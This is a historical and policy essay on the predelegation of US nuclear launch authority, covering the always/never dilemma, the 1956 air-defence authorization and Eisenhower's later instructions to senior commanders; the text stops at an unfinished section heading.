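# Predelegation of nuclear launch authority and the always/never dilemma

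## What the always/never dilemma is and how launch authority can be shared

Predelegation of nuclear launch authority means that a head of government authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, without a further order. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly introduced it in the United States in the 1950s, and other nuclear states have since made similar arrangements. It usually covers the case in which the leader is dead or cannot be reached when a decision is needed. It is also relevant to the newer question of whether a machine should ever be able to start a nuclear launch with no further human decision, since the people who set up such a machine would also be deciding in advance.

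If only one person in a country may order nuclear retaliation, an enemy might prevent it by killing that person or cutting the links that carry the order, without having to find and destroy every missile, bomber and submarine. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. American planners still worried about it in the 1980s. Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), quote a 1978 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, on an attack that catches the president in Washington. The president could command the forces until the warheads arrived, or try to escape and survive, "but not both".

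Letting more people order a nuclear launch makes it more likely that someone can give the order when it is needed, but any of them could also give it when it is not.

### The dilemma and a third demand

Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, named this conflict the always/never dilemma and analyzed it in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack. They must never go off by accident, and nobody may ever use them without such an order. Scott Sagan concludes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible". In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that political leaders wanted forces able to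 destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any time, whether the United States struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic attack. The same leaders wanted there never to be a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use.

This definition does not rule out a properly ordered launch based on false information. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning and the forces carry it out, the weapons have worked when properly ordered and nobody has used them without a proper order. Both halves of the dilemma are satisfied, yet the result is a nuclear war started by mistake. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle makes a related distinction in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists: the American system guards strongly against accidental and unauthorized launches, while protection against miscalculation depends on the people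 involved. A commander with predelegated authority could make the same mistake by acting on false information, even in good faith and within the instructions.

Feaver and Geers add a third demand, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Political leaders want civilian control of nuclear weapons, and far stricter control than they exercise over conventional forces. This demand is distinct from "never". An arsenal that fired reliably on a general's order and at no other time would meet both halves of the dilemma but leave out elected leaders. President Harry Truman had this danger in mind in July 1948, when the defense secretary wanted the armed forces to take custody of atomic bombs. Knight-Boyle recounts that Truman did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one. The bombs of the time had no locks, so whoever held one could detonate it, and Truman left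 them with a civilian agency. The drawback was that the military would have had to collect the weapons before it could use them.

### Authority, capability and two styles of control

Truman's worry depends on the distinction between authority, which is permission to use a weapon, and capability, which is the physical ability to use it. In *Pressing the Button*, Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais (2019) observe that in most if not all nuclear-armed countries, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than capability.

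The authority to launch and the ability to launch can exist separately. Bill Clinton reportedly lost, for months, the codes that prove to a command center that the caller is the president. He still had full authority to order a launch during that time but might have been unable to exercise it. American submarine crews, by contrast, had no general permission to start a nuclear war, but they could physically launch their missiles if they lost contact with Washington. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon did not finish removing that ability until 1997, when the last coded control devices were fitted.

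Governments can arrange the ability to launch in two broad ways. Under assertive control, central orders, codes and locks prevent the people who hold the weapons from using them on their own, so a force that loses contact with the center does not launch. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can use them without anything more from the center. Vipin Narang's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) describes the first kind of force as designed to fail safe and the second as designed to fail deadly. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) China seems to use assertive control, since it appears to hold back the ability to launch until as late as possible, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. British missile submarines are under delegative control, because each one carries everything its crew needs to launch.

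Narang thinks the two labels mislead if one treats them as permanent. Every state has to hand over the ability to use its weapons at some point, or it could never use them, but some do so in peacetime and others early, midway or late in a conflict. A state may keep its warheads in storage in peacetime and then give its field units nearly free use of them within days of a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, considers states that delegate early in a crisis especially dangerous to stability. It is hard to be sure which state belongs in which category because governments hide the details, and Narang concedes that scholars often infer command arrangements from a state's general strategy. Feaver's article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, from the winter of 1992–93, took a deductive approach because there was little reliable data.

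Delegative control means that commanders or crews are able to launch nuclear weapons themselves, while predelegation means that they have been authorized in advance to do so. A general with written permission to fire but no code to unlock the weapon has predelegated authority but cannot use it. A submarine crew that is able to fire but not permitted to is under delegative control without predelegation.

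### Sole authority in the United States

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, an arrangement known as sole authority. It rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and on decades of policy. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* quotes Defense Department reports from 2013 and 2024, under two different presidents, that describe it in nearly the same terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order.

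Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on their use. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army chief of staff wrote by hand on a memorandum that no further bomb was to fall on Japan "without express authority from the President". The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948. Knight-Boyle points out that the usual argument for it today, that a single decision-maker can respond fast, is nearly the reverse of the original one.

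Speed matters because missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that time. Satellites and radars would have to detect the launch, officers assess it, and a conference of advisers reach the president. Some analysts estimate that this would leave under ten minutes for the decision. The president would choose from a book of prepared strike plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and read out an identifying code from a card. The Pentagon's command center would then send a short encrypted order to the launch crews. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the crews received it, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

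Officers must refuse an illegal order, but this is a weaker check than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Only the senior officers who speak to the president would know enough to have such doubts. A missile crew in an underground bunker receives an authenticated message and has almost no way to tell why the president sent it.

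Most of the current argument in Washington is about a president who is reachable but reckless. Representative Scott Peters, in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, defends a bill that would require the defense secretary to certify that an order for a nuclear first strike is valid and legal. Peters concedes that critics have a point when they say it would constrain a president in a crisis. Rachel Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, urges caution about such legislation. Lewis and Tertrais would have Congress require the president to consult a few senior officials when time allows, without giving them a veto. None of these proposals addresses the opposite failure, in which an attack is under way and the president does not answer.

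### Three answers to a missing president

The most orthodox answer is legal succession. If the president dies, the whole office passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, then to the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then to the cabinet in the order in which Congress created the departments. Nobody disputes its legitimacy, but Feaver and Geers doubt that it would work fast enough. A nuclear attack could kill many of these people at once or leave them unable to communicate. War planning is also so secret and complicated that probably no more than a handful of them would be ready to run a nuclear war.

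Devolution of command transfers only military command. The presidency still passes through the legal line of succession, but command of the forces passes from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the next most senior officer, and so on down. (Lewis and Tertrais use the word more broadly, for any automatic transfer of launch authority to another institution, such as a government minister.) Devolution is quicker than legal succession, but the person commanding the forces may soon be someone other than the lawful president. Feaver and Geers doubt that American civilians would ever agree to it, or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. They also describe a practical problem of "multiple presidents". If the secretary of defense lost contact, a general took over, and the secretary's link then came back and failed again, units in the field could receive orders from both.

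Under predelegation, the president decides beforehand what certain commanders may do if no order can reach them. He keeps both his office and his command, and the instruction stands in for the order he would presumably have given. Feaver and Geers prefer predelegation to the alternatives mainly on legal grounds. Formal authority stays with the elected leader, and a commander who acts within the instruction acts lawfully. The president can make the permission as narrow or as broad as he likes, and can take back control once communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, while a communications network that could survive every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive, if anyone could build it. Feaver and Geers add that political leaders must understand what they have signed. Otherwise leaders and officers will come to understand the rules differently, and may not discover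 this until a crisis.

Feaver and Geers's main objection to predelegation follows from its purpose. It has to work when every link to the political leadership is gone, so the commander must already hold everything a legitimate launch order requires, including any code that would otherwise come from the president. But then the commander can issue such an order at any time, even when the president can be reached, and nobody further down the chain could tell it from a proper one. The conditions in the instruction limit the commander's authority to launch but not the capability, so the only remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity. The military takes great trouble to ensure that integrity, but Feaver and Geers still consider the risk "not inconsequential".

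This seems to conflict with their other claim, that predelegation appears to reinforce civilian control, though both can be true if one is about law and the other about what happens in a war. The president gives up no legal authority, but a general may have to judge whether the stated conditions have been met, and nobody can write those conditions precisely for a war that nobody has seen. Tightly worded conditions may not fit the war that comes, and loosening them leaves the general to make policy. Returning control to the president is also harder than writing the rule for it. The commander's permission is supposed to lapse once the president can be reached again, but by then the missiles may already be in the air.

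### An illustrative calculation

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the conflict works, not to estimate any real force. Two officers share control of a weapon. When a response is due, each is able to act with probability 0.9; otherwise the officer is dead, cut off or unable to decide. When no response is due, each acts wrongly with probability 0.01. Neither officer's actions affect the other's.

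Suppose two officers act independently, and each has a 90% chance of responding when they should and a 1% chance of launching in error. If both must agree, the chance of a response is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of an error is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If either officer can launch alone, the chance of a response rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%, but the chance of an error rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%.

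| Rule | Responds when it should | Acts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 90% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% |
| Either suffices | 99% | 1.99% |

Going from "both" to "either" cuts missed responses from 19% to 1% but makes mistaken launches 199 times as likely. The rule counts only how many officers say yes, and a mistaken yes counts as much as a justified one, so making it easier to reach a yes allows more launches of both kinds. Predelegation moves toward "either suffices", with the president and the commander as the two officers. Formally, the commander may launch only when the president is out of reach, but the commander is able to launch at any time.

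These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A false radar warning would reach both officers at once. If their errors always coincided, requiring both to agree would leave the error rate at 1%, the same as with a single officer. Likewise, one warhead could kill both if they worked in the same building.

Adding more people and requiring only some of them to agree can, at least on paper, reduce both the risk of failing to launch when ordered and the risk of launching when not ordered. American land-based missiles work roughly this way. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. With the invented figures above, and assuming independence throughout, such a squadron would respond 99.4% of the time and launch wrongly about once in ten million. This arrangement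 protects well against a rogue crew or a destroyed bunker, but it gives no protection against a forged order that looks genuine, because all five crews would receive the same order. A commander with predelegated authority could send one.

### Measures that help both sides

The other solution is to keep the rule and make each officer more likely to be able to act. If better communications raised that probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the force that requires both officers to agree would respond 98% of the time, and its error rate would stay at 0.01%.

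The United States spends heavily on nuclear command and control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes hardened communications satellites, a modified Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command center if those on the ground are destroyed, and other aircraft that relay orders to submarines. Warning officers also compare two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, before they report an attack, which reduces the risk that one faulty sensor starts a war. Forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines, also let the president wait for better information.

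These measures do not remove the dilemma. A flying command post helps with both the "always" and the "never" side as long as its crew only passes on the president's orders, but letting the crew issue its own orders would be predelegation. Submarines survive by hiding, which also makes them harder to reach, and that is an argument for letting their crews launch on their own. New equipment also brings new weaknesses. Knight-Boyle expects the modernized network to be more vulnerable to cyberattack than the old one, which had no connection to the internet, and American officials worry about Russian and Chinese weapons that could destroy satellites.

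The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of maintaining and modernizing the American warning and communications network at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, and few other nuclear states could afford anything like it. The United States also lacked such a network in the mid-1950s, when it had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to get a presidential order to its forces. But it could predelegate launch authority immediately with a signed instruction.

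## Nuclear air-defence weapons and the first advance authorization, 1956

Eisenhower signed the first advance authorization in April 1956. It allowed officers to fire nuclear weapons at enemy bombers over the United States and its coasts, but not to attack the Soviet Union.

### Why air defense came first

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American planners feared a surprise raid by long-range bombers and doubted that they could stop one. Bombers flew too high and too fast for anti-aircraft guns, and a fighter pilot had to find a bomber, catch it and hit it. A nuclear warhead only had to explode near the bomber. Time reported in 1957 that one burst could destroy a bomber anywhere within two to five cubic miles of sky. Steven Call describes a second argument in Pach, Call and colleagues' *Roundtable Review* (2012), a discussion among historians. Shooting a bomber down with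 ordinary explosives might scatter the nuclear material it carried across the crash site, whereas a nuclear blast was supposed to destroy the bomb along with the plane.

The Air Force's Air Defense Command wanted nuclear air-defence weapons so early that it first considered having fighters toss existing atomic bombs at enemy aircraft. It dropped the idea after tests in 1954, according to the command's own history, Ray's *Nuclear Armament*. Three main weapons entered service from 1957 onward. The Genie was an unguided 1.5-kiloton rocket that a fighter could fire at a target about six miles away. The Nike-Hercules was an Army missile based at more than 120 sites near cities and air bases. The BOMARC was an Air Force missile that flew hundreds of miles, guided from the ground, and carried a 6.5-kiloton warhead, about half as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

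In the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the historian Christopher Bright calculates that these weapons made up as much as one-fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961. The Wilson Center's *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era* puts their number above 3,500. The government has never released an exact count.

A nuclear weapon's larger blast made up for poor aim, but defenders still had little time to act. A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour would get more than 80 miles closer to its target during a ten-minute search for the president.

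### From the Killian panel to the authorization

In August 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how technology could protect the country from surprise attack. Killian's panel of 42 outside experts reported in February 1955. It recommended that nuclear warheads become "the major armament" of American air defense, and that the military receive "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The panel wanted defenders to strike as soon as the warning system identified enemy bombers, while the planes were still far from their targets. Every use of an atomic weapon then required the president's permission, and the panel doubted that anyone could obtain it in the short, hectic period after detection.

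A practice alert in June 1955 gave the panel's worry some support. In a letter to Eisenhower the following March, the Department of Defense (1956) warned that the exercise had revealed possible serious delays in authorization and notification, even without an attack disrupting the officials' work. The letter was about moving weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military, and the department stressed that a transfer did not imply any authority to use them. Eisenhower transferred custody of nuclear weapons to the armed services at about the same time as he gave air defenders permission to fire them.

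Eisenhower gave the permission on April 18, 1956, in a document titled "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense". James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarized its scope two years later in his *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The authorization applied in the United States, its territories and possessions, and in the coastal air defense identification zones, belts of offshore airspace where approaching aircraft must identify themselves. Government reviewers have kept a third item on Lay's list secret. *The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense* (Bright, 2012) quotes two of the conditions: officers could use the weapons against an aircraft that "commits a hostile act" or one "manifestly hostile in intent".

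Eisenhower would almost surely have given the same order himself. He told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1956 that he would "certainly" use nuclear anti-aircraft weapons against any plane attacking the United States.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, trace the commanders' authority to this document together with a 1952 policy on engaging hostile aircraft. They put both into practice through procedures dated December 7, 1956, and the first Genies went on duty on January 1. New rules of engagement followed in May 1957, partly because nuclear weapons were arriving. NORAD's *Historical Summary, July 1956*, an official history, sets them out. Commanders down to the level of an air division, which defended one region, could declare an aircraft hostile if it had no proper flight clearance and presented a clear danger to the country.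 They also needed one of five further grounds:

- it carried the markings of an enemy state;
- it was in a coastal zone and heading for the mainland;
- it failed to meet the identification standards after an air defense warning;
- it seemed to belong to a group of aircraft whose behavior showed beyond reasonable doubt that an attack was under way;
- intelligence indicated that it was on its way to attack.

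It is less clear whether a commander had to try to contact Washington first. Bright writes that the authority applied only when a commander could not reach more senior officials. NORAD's summary of the May 1957 rules includes no such requirement, and the general in charge of air defense did not mention one when a magazine asked him.

### How the secret leaked

The Pentagon announced in February 1957 that it was deploying nuclear air-defense weapons at home, and newspapers mostly approved. The advance permission to use them was supposed to stay secret. That September, *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, who led the Continental Air Defense Command, whether he needed the president's permission to fire an atomic rocket. Partridge said yes, but added that the president had already approved using any weapon the command had against a hostile aircraft, "without reference to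 anybody". He said he did not have to wire Washington, though his officers would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

Hardly anyone reacted for a year. Then in October 1958 Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* cited the interview and reported that air defenders could fire a nuclear weapon in combat "without the specific approval of President Eisenhower". The report caused a stir, and Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles asked for an explanation. He learned that the Pentagon had approved the magazine article before publication and that Partridge's command had since used it to brief other journalists. Quarles objected that a message a month earlier had withdrawn permission to discuss the subject. Partridge had disregarded the message because it was unclear whether it applied to his command. Quarles told Eisenhower that Partridge was sorry, expressed some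 sympathy for the general's confusion, and promised clearer rules on secrecy.

Bright calls the disclosure accidental, but the inquiry points more to confusion, since the Pentagon had cleared the interview. Partridge's answer matters more than the breach of secrecy. If Bright is right that commanders could act only when they could not reach senior officials, Partridge, who held the authority, publicly described it as broader than it was. He may have been simplifying for a magazine.

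### The cables of October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis was a clearer case of officers and their superiors working from different assumptions. American commanders feared that Soviet Il-28 bombers based in Cuba would attack the southeastern United States, where the Army had no anti-aircraft missiles. On October 24, General John Gerhart, commander of the joint American and Canadian air defense command (NORAD), sent a mobile Nike-Hercules battalion by train from Texas to the Miami area.

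The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives. Gerhart objected in a cable to the Joint Chiefs that it was "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" if Soviet bombers came in from Cuba. He reminded them that NORAD already had authority to use nuclear weapons in certain cases and asked whether the Florida plan changed that authority. He pointed out that Nike-Hercules units in most places had no conventional warheads.

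The Joint Chiefs replied that air defense around Florida was to be non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, on duty in their war room, then asked his subordinates whether it was "a fact" that the sites across the country had so few conventional warheads. They told him that it was mostly true, and that 34 sites had two each, or 68 in total.

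The order was workable in Florida because all 72 missiles on the train from Texas carried conventional explosives. Most batteries elsewhere would have had almost nothing to fire under the same order, because by 1962 the Army had equipped its batteries on the assumption that they would use nuclear warheads. The Joint Chiefs could restrict the permission by cable, but nobody could re-equip the batteries in the middle of a crisis. The cables are also somewhat reassuring, because they show that Gerhart asked for a ruling even though he believed he had the authority and thought the restriction was a mistake. The Joint Chiefs were able to give him one because communications were working.

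By Bright's account, the air-defense authority probably lasted until about 1976, when few of the weapons were left.

### Whether defensive predelegation is safer

Feaver and Geers, who study the nuclear precedent for lessons about cyber defense, think the case for predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons than for offensive ones. A defensive weapon is useful only for a few minutes, so waiting for an order may make it worthless. A mistake would probably also do less harm, since the warhead would explode mainly over the United States or Canada, whereas an offensive weapon would explode on enemy territory and put the enemy under great pressure to respond.

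The physical evidence mostly supports them. The Killian panel estimated that all the air-defense warheads together would have about as much explosive power as a single strategic weapon. This was a fair estimate for the Genie. The Air Force built storage for about 3,150 of them, which at 1.5 kilotons each would total about 4.7 megatons, and one large hydrogen bomb of the period could match that. In July 1957 five Air Force officers volunteered to stand in the Nevada desert while a Genie exploded 18,000 feet above them, and none was hurt. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in 1958 that high-altitude explosions produced the most dangerous fallout. Killian and the president's other science advisers answered that the danger came from explosions near the ground, which draw up debris and make it radioactive. The advisers had the better argument about the danger to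 people living under the explosion.

All this assumes that the weapon explodes at the intended height. Ray worried that a detonation on the ground might destroy an entire air defense unit, spread radioactive material for miles and even start an "accidental war", though he thought this last possibility remote. In June 1960 a fire engulfed a BOMARC in New Jersey, and its warhead melted but did not explode. Such accidents can happen whether or not anyone has advance authority. But the demand for instant use was also a reason to keep thousands of warheads ready near cities, so the risk of accidents grew along with the risk from advance authority.

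A more direct objection is that air defenders might misidentify friendly aircraft. They had to judge unfamiliar aircraft all the time, while generals with authority to retaliate would have to decide whether to use it perhaps once, in a war. For its northern radar line, the Continental Air Defense Command proposed to accept flights up to an hour or 100 nautical miles off their filed plans. The Joint Chiefs' initial goal was to recognize at least 95 percent of the friendly aircraft detected, which would still have left up to one in twenty unrecognized.

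The command had some good safeguards in peacetime. The first fighter to approach an unknown aircraft had to carry conventional weapons, and fighters flew with nuclear weapons only when they moved Genies to other airfields during the Cuban crisis. Missile crews normally had to hold their fire unless a target had been identified as hostile or was committing a hostile act. But the rules were loosest after an air defense warning, when confusion was most likely. Failure to meet the identification standards then became a reason to declare an aircraft hostile, and a missile had no pilot to take a closer look.

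Exercises showed how bad the confusion could be. When American bombers tested the defenses with electronic jamming in October 1956 and January 1957, one regional commander reported that they had "completely jammed our radar". Navy planes flying very high or very low evaded detection almost as well without jamming. The defenders detected 30 of 120 planes in June 1956 and 12 of 42 a year later. Because the defense missed most of the attackers, it offered rather little on the "always" side in return for its risks on the "never" side.

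For Canadians, these weapons were less obviously defensive. Soviet bombers would probably have crossed Canada on their way south, so the early interception that the Killian panel wanted would often have meant nuclear explosions over Canadian territory. Benjamin Greene, in Pach and colleagues, notes that the administration limited the advance authority to weapons that would not cross Canadian airspace. Under temporary procedures from June 1957, American missile units around Detroit and Buffalo needed a Canadian commander's permission to engage a target over Canada. Canada also kept tighter control over its own forces. Outside an air raid alert, only the head of its air defense or his deputy could order an attack on an unidentified aircraft that had not committed a hostile act. These rules protected Canadians but restored some of the delay that predelegation was meant to remove.

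The same problem came up with other allies. At the end of 1957, American forces at Thule in Greenland were still using temporary engagement rules that Denmark had not approved, according to NORAD's *Historical Summary, July-December 1957*. Herter (1959), then secretary of state, and the defense secretary proposed a similar advance authorization for American atomic weapons in Britain's air defense, under rules that both governments would agree on. The United States also sent nuclear air-defense weapons to West Germany, South Korea and Okinawa, among other places (Norris, 2010, *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era*). Eisenhower took foreign objections seriously. In July 1958 he stopped a live test of the Genie and Nike-Hercules over the Gulf of Mexico a week before it was due, after his secretary of state had consulted Cuba and Mexico and advised moving it to the Pacific.

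A mistaken air-defense launch would therefore have been much less destructive, weapon for weapon, than a mistaken strike on the Soviet Union, but it might have escalated. During an alert, officers who saw a nuclear flash over an American city might have taken it for a Soviet bomb. That error became more dangerous once other commanders had advance authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. Eisenhower approved a wider authorization that provided for such retaliation in May 1957.

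## Eisenhower's instructions to his senior commanders, 1957–1960

The authorization Eisenhower approved on May 22, 1957, kept the existing permission to use nuclear weapons for air defense. It also let commanders use them against an attack on the United States from the sea, in defense of American forces abroad or in international waters, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The permission to retaliate meant a general might order the bombing of the Soviet Union without hearing from the president.

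The new permissions did not take effect immediately. As Lay explained, the Defense Department first had to write detailed instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve the result. This took until 1959, and Eisenhower kept changing the text.

### The first drafts and the meeting of June 1958

Eisenhower was already familiar with the idea that American forces overseas might need nuclear weapons to defend themselves. In December 1954 the White House (1954) recorded his view that the United States could keep forces in Europe only if it stayed free to start using nuclear weapons when those forces were threatened.

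Early drafts of the authorization covered two situations, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). One was an attack on American territory by air or sea that left no time to consult the president. The other was an enemy attack that prevented the president from deciding at all, when commanders had to protect forces abroad or retaliate for a nuclear attack at home. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, considers the conditions in the February 6, 1957 draft very broad, since a hostile attack almost anywhere would have met them. But the draft excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor forces, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed, and required them to report to the president immediately.

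On June 27, 1958, Eisenhower met Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and senior defense officials to settle two disagreements about the instructions. State Department officials saw a great political advantage in the president keeping control of nuclear weapons, but Dulles did not press the point. The other disagreement was about allies. Dulles feared that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Eisenhower seemed less worried. He intended only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

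Eisenhower was more concerned about how far down the authority would go. He said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that a rapid response might require "greater delegation".

The meeting ended in a compromise. Commanders could not use nuclear weapons to defend their forces if doing so violated an agreement with the host country, but the State Department would try to revise any agreement that prevented such use. Each commander would receive a single sealed copy of his own orders, with guidance on the countries that concerned him.

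### What Eisenhower changed

On September 10, 1958, Gordon Gray, the president's special assistant for national security, discussed a revised draft with Eisenhower for about an hour and a half. Gray's notes, which the State Department published as *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, record several objections, most of which narrowed the draft.

The draft listed a submarine trying to enter a major American harbor underwater as an example of an attack. Lay had already pointed out that this did not fit well with the draft's definition of an attack as a major assault. Eisenhower emphatically rejected the example. The United States had other ways to deal with a submarine once it had found one, and he compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. He presumably meant that a country can send a vessel or aircraft where it is unwelcome without starting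 a war.

He also thought the rules for defending forces abroad were too general. Lay had warned that the draft let commanders strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. With long-range weapons, such a defense could amount to retaliation. Eisenhower did not want commanders authorized to answer an attack on American forces overseas with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union if the continental United States was neither involved nor threatened.

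Eisenhower's longest objection was that commanders might launch nuclear strikes on misleading reports. The draft did not specify how a commander would authenticate a report of a nuclear attack on the United States. Eisenhower recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had mistaken for news. He wanted it to be very clear that the commander knew "in fact" that an attack had occurred, and he wanted to approve personally each commander who could order retaliation.

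Finally, he added the word "clearly" to the general condition, so that commanders could act when the urgency of time and circumstances "clearly" did not permit a decision by the president.

Officials brought the text back to Eisenhower on December 19. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he tested it with examples and asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray said they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, added that commanders could pursue the attackers into any territory, but into the Soviet Union only if the United States had been attacked.

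Eisenhower then asked whether, if an enemy submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese planes sank in China in 1937, as exactly the type of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. He thought American forces might reasonably hit Chinese bases that threatened them, but not drop big weapons on Chungking, a large city far inland. Quarles answered that the document set out only principles, and that separate orders to each commander would deal with such contingencies. Eisenhower dropped the subject but kept the document for further study instead of approving it.

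Eisenhower approved the general instructions early in 1959, subject to revision, and officials were still revising them in May 1960. The National Security Archive's earlier account put his approval in late 1959. The two dates probably refer to different documents, because the surviving orders to individual commanders date from about December 1959.

On November 2, 1959, shortly before those orders, Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles. He still worried about wording that might seem to be "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

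### The rules as a decision procedure

Large parts of the instructions remain secret, but the released documents give most of the steps a commander had to follow before using nuclear weapons for purposes other than air defense. Air defense kept its separate rules from 1956.

1. He had to be an authorizing commander, the instructions' name for a senior officer who held this authority. They included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands. The 1957 authorization allowed the authority to extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but Eisenhower insisted on approving any such extension himself.
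2. There had to be an attack, which the August 1958 draft defined as a major assault posing "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces. Later examples included a submarine launching missiles at the United States and a major Soviet or Chinese assault in an area that major American forces occupied.
3. The president, or whoever was entitled to act for him, had to be unable to decide in time. How hard the commander had to try to reach him depended on the kind of attack.
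4. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, the commander had to authenticate that it had happened, using procedures that the president had approved.
5. He could attack only the targets permitted for that kind of attack, and only in "circumstances of grave necessity".
6. If he was defending forces in a foreign country or retaliating from one, he had to respect any agreement with its government.
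7. His authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a lawful stand-in.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs' orders to the head of the Strategic Air Command, also made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

The sixth step varied widely by country. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes an official list from 1961 that recorded "no limitations" on American use of nuclear weapons in West Germany, South Korea and Okinawa. Japan's government had to give permission for combat operations from its territory, and Norway and Iceland had to consent before American forces could use any bases there. In Italy, the United States would decide for itself whether it was acting in accordance with NATO's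 plans.

Britain had the most explicit arrangement. Under the U.S. and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would speak personally and decide together whether to send nuclear forces into action from British bases. The published parts do not provide for a general to take the president's place.

### Bombers and submarines compared with the other cases

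The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) gives the clearest account of how hard a commander had to try to reach the president. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote it on September 23. It covers instructions that Johnson had updated that March, and officials described the updated version as basically the same as Eisenhower's.

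| Situation | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
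| Nuclear attack on the United States, once it has happened | Every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

A commander could act almost automatically against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles. He could do so even while still in contact with Washington, if he judged that calling would take too long. Bundy attributed this difference to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas.

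Bundy had a political reason to stress the distinction. Johnson was running for re-election against Barry Goldwater, who had brought up predelegation, and Bundy suggested that the White House might reflect the distinction in its public statements. But the distinction predated the campaign. In September 1958 Eisenhower first asked why forces could not simply shoot down a plane or sink a submarine with conventional weapons, then decided that nuclear anti-aircraft warheads and depth charges might be appropriate. He remained more cautious about nuclear strikes on land.

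The phrase about preserving the command applies only to the last row of the table. A commander whose forces were being destroyed could stop trying to reach the president sooner than one about to order an attack on the Soviet Union.

### A conventional attack in Germany

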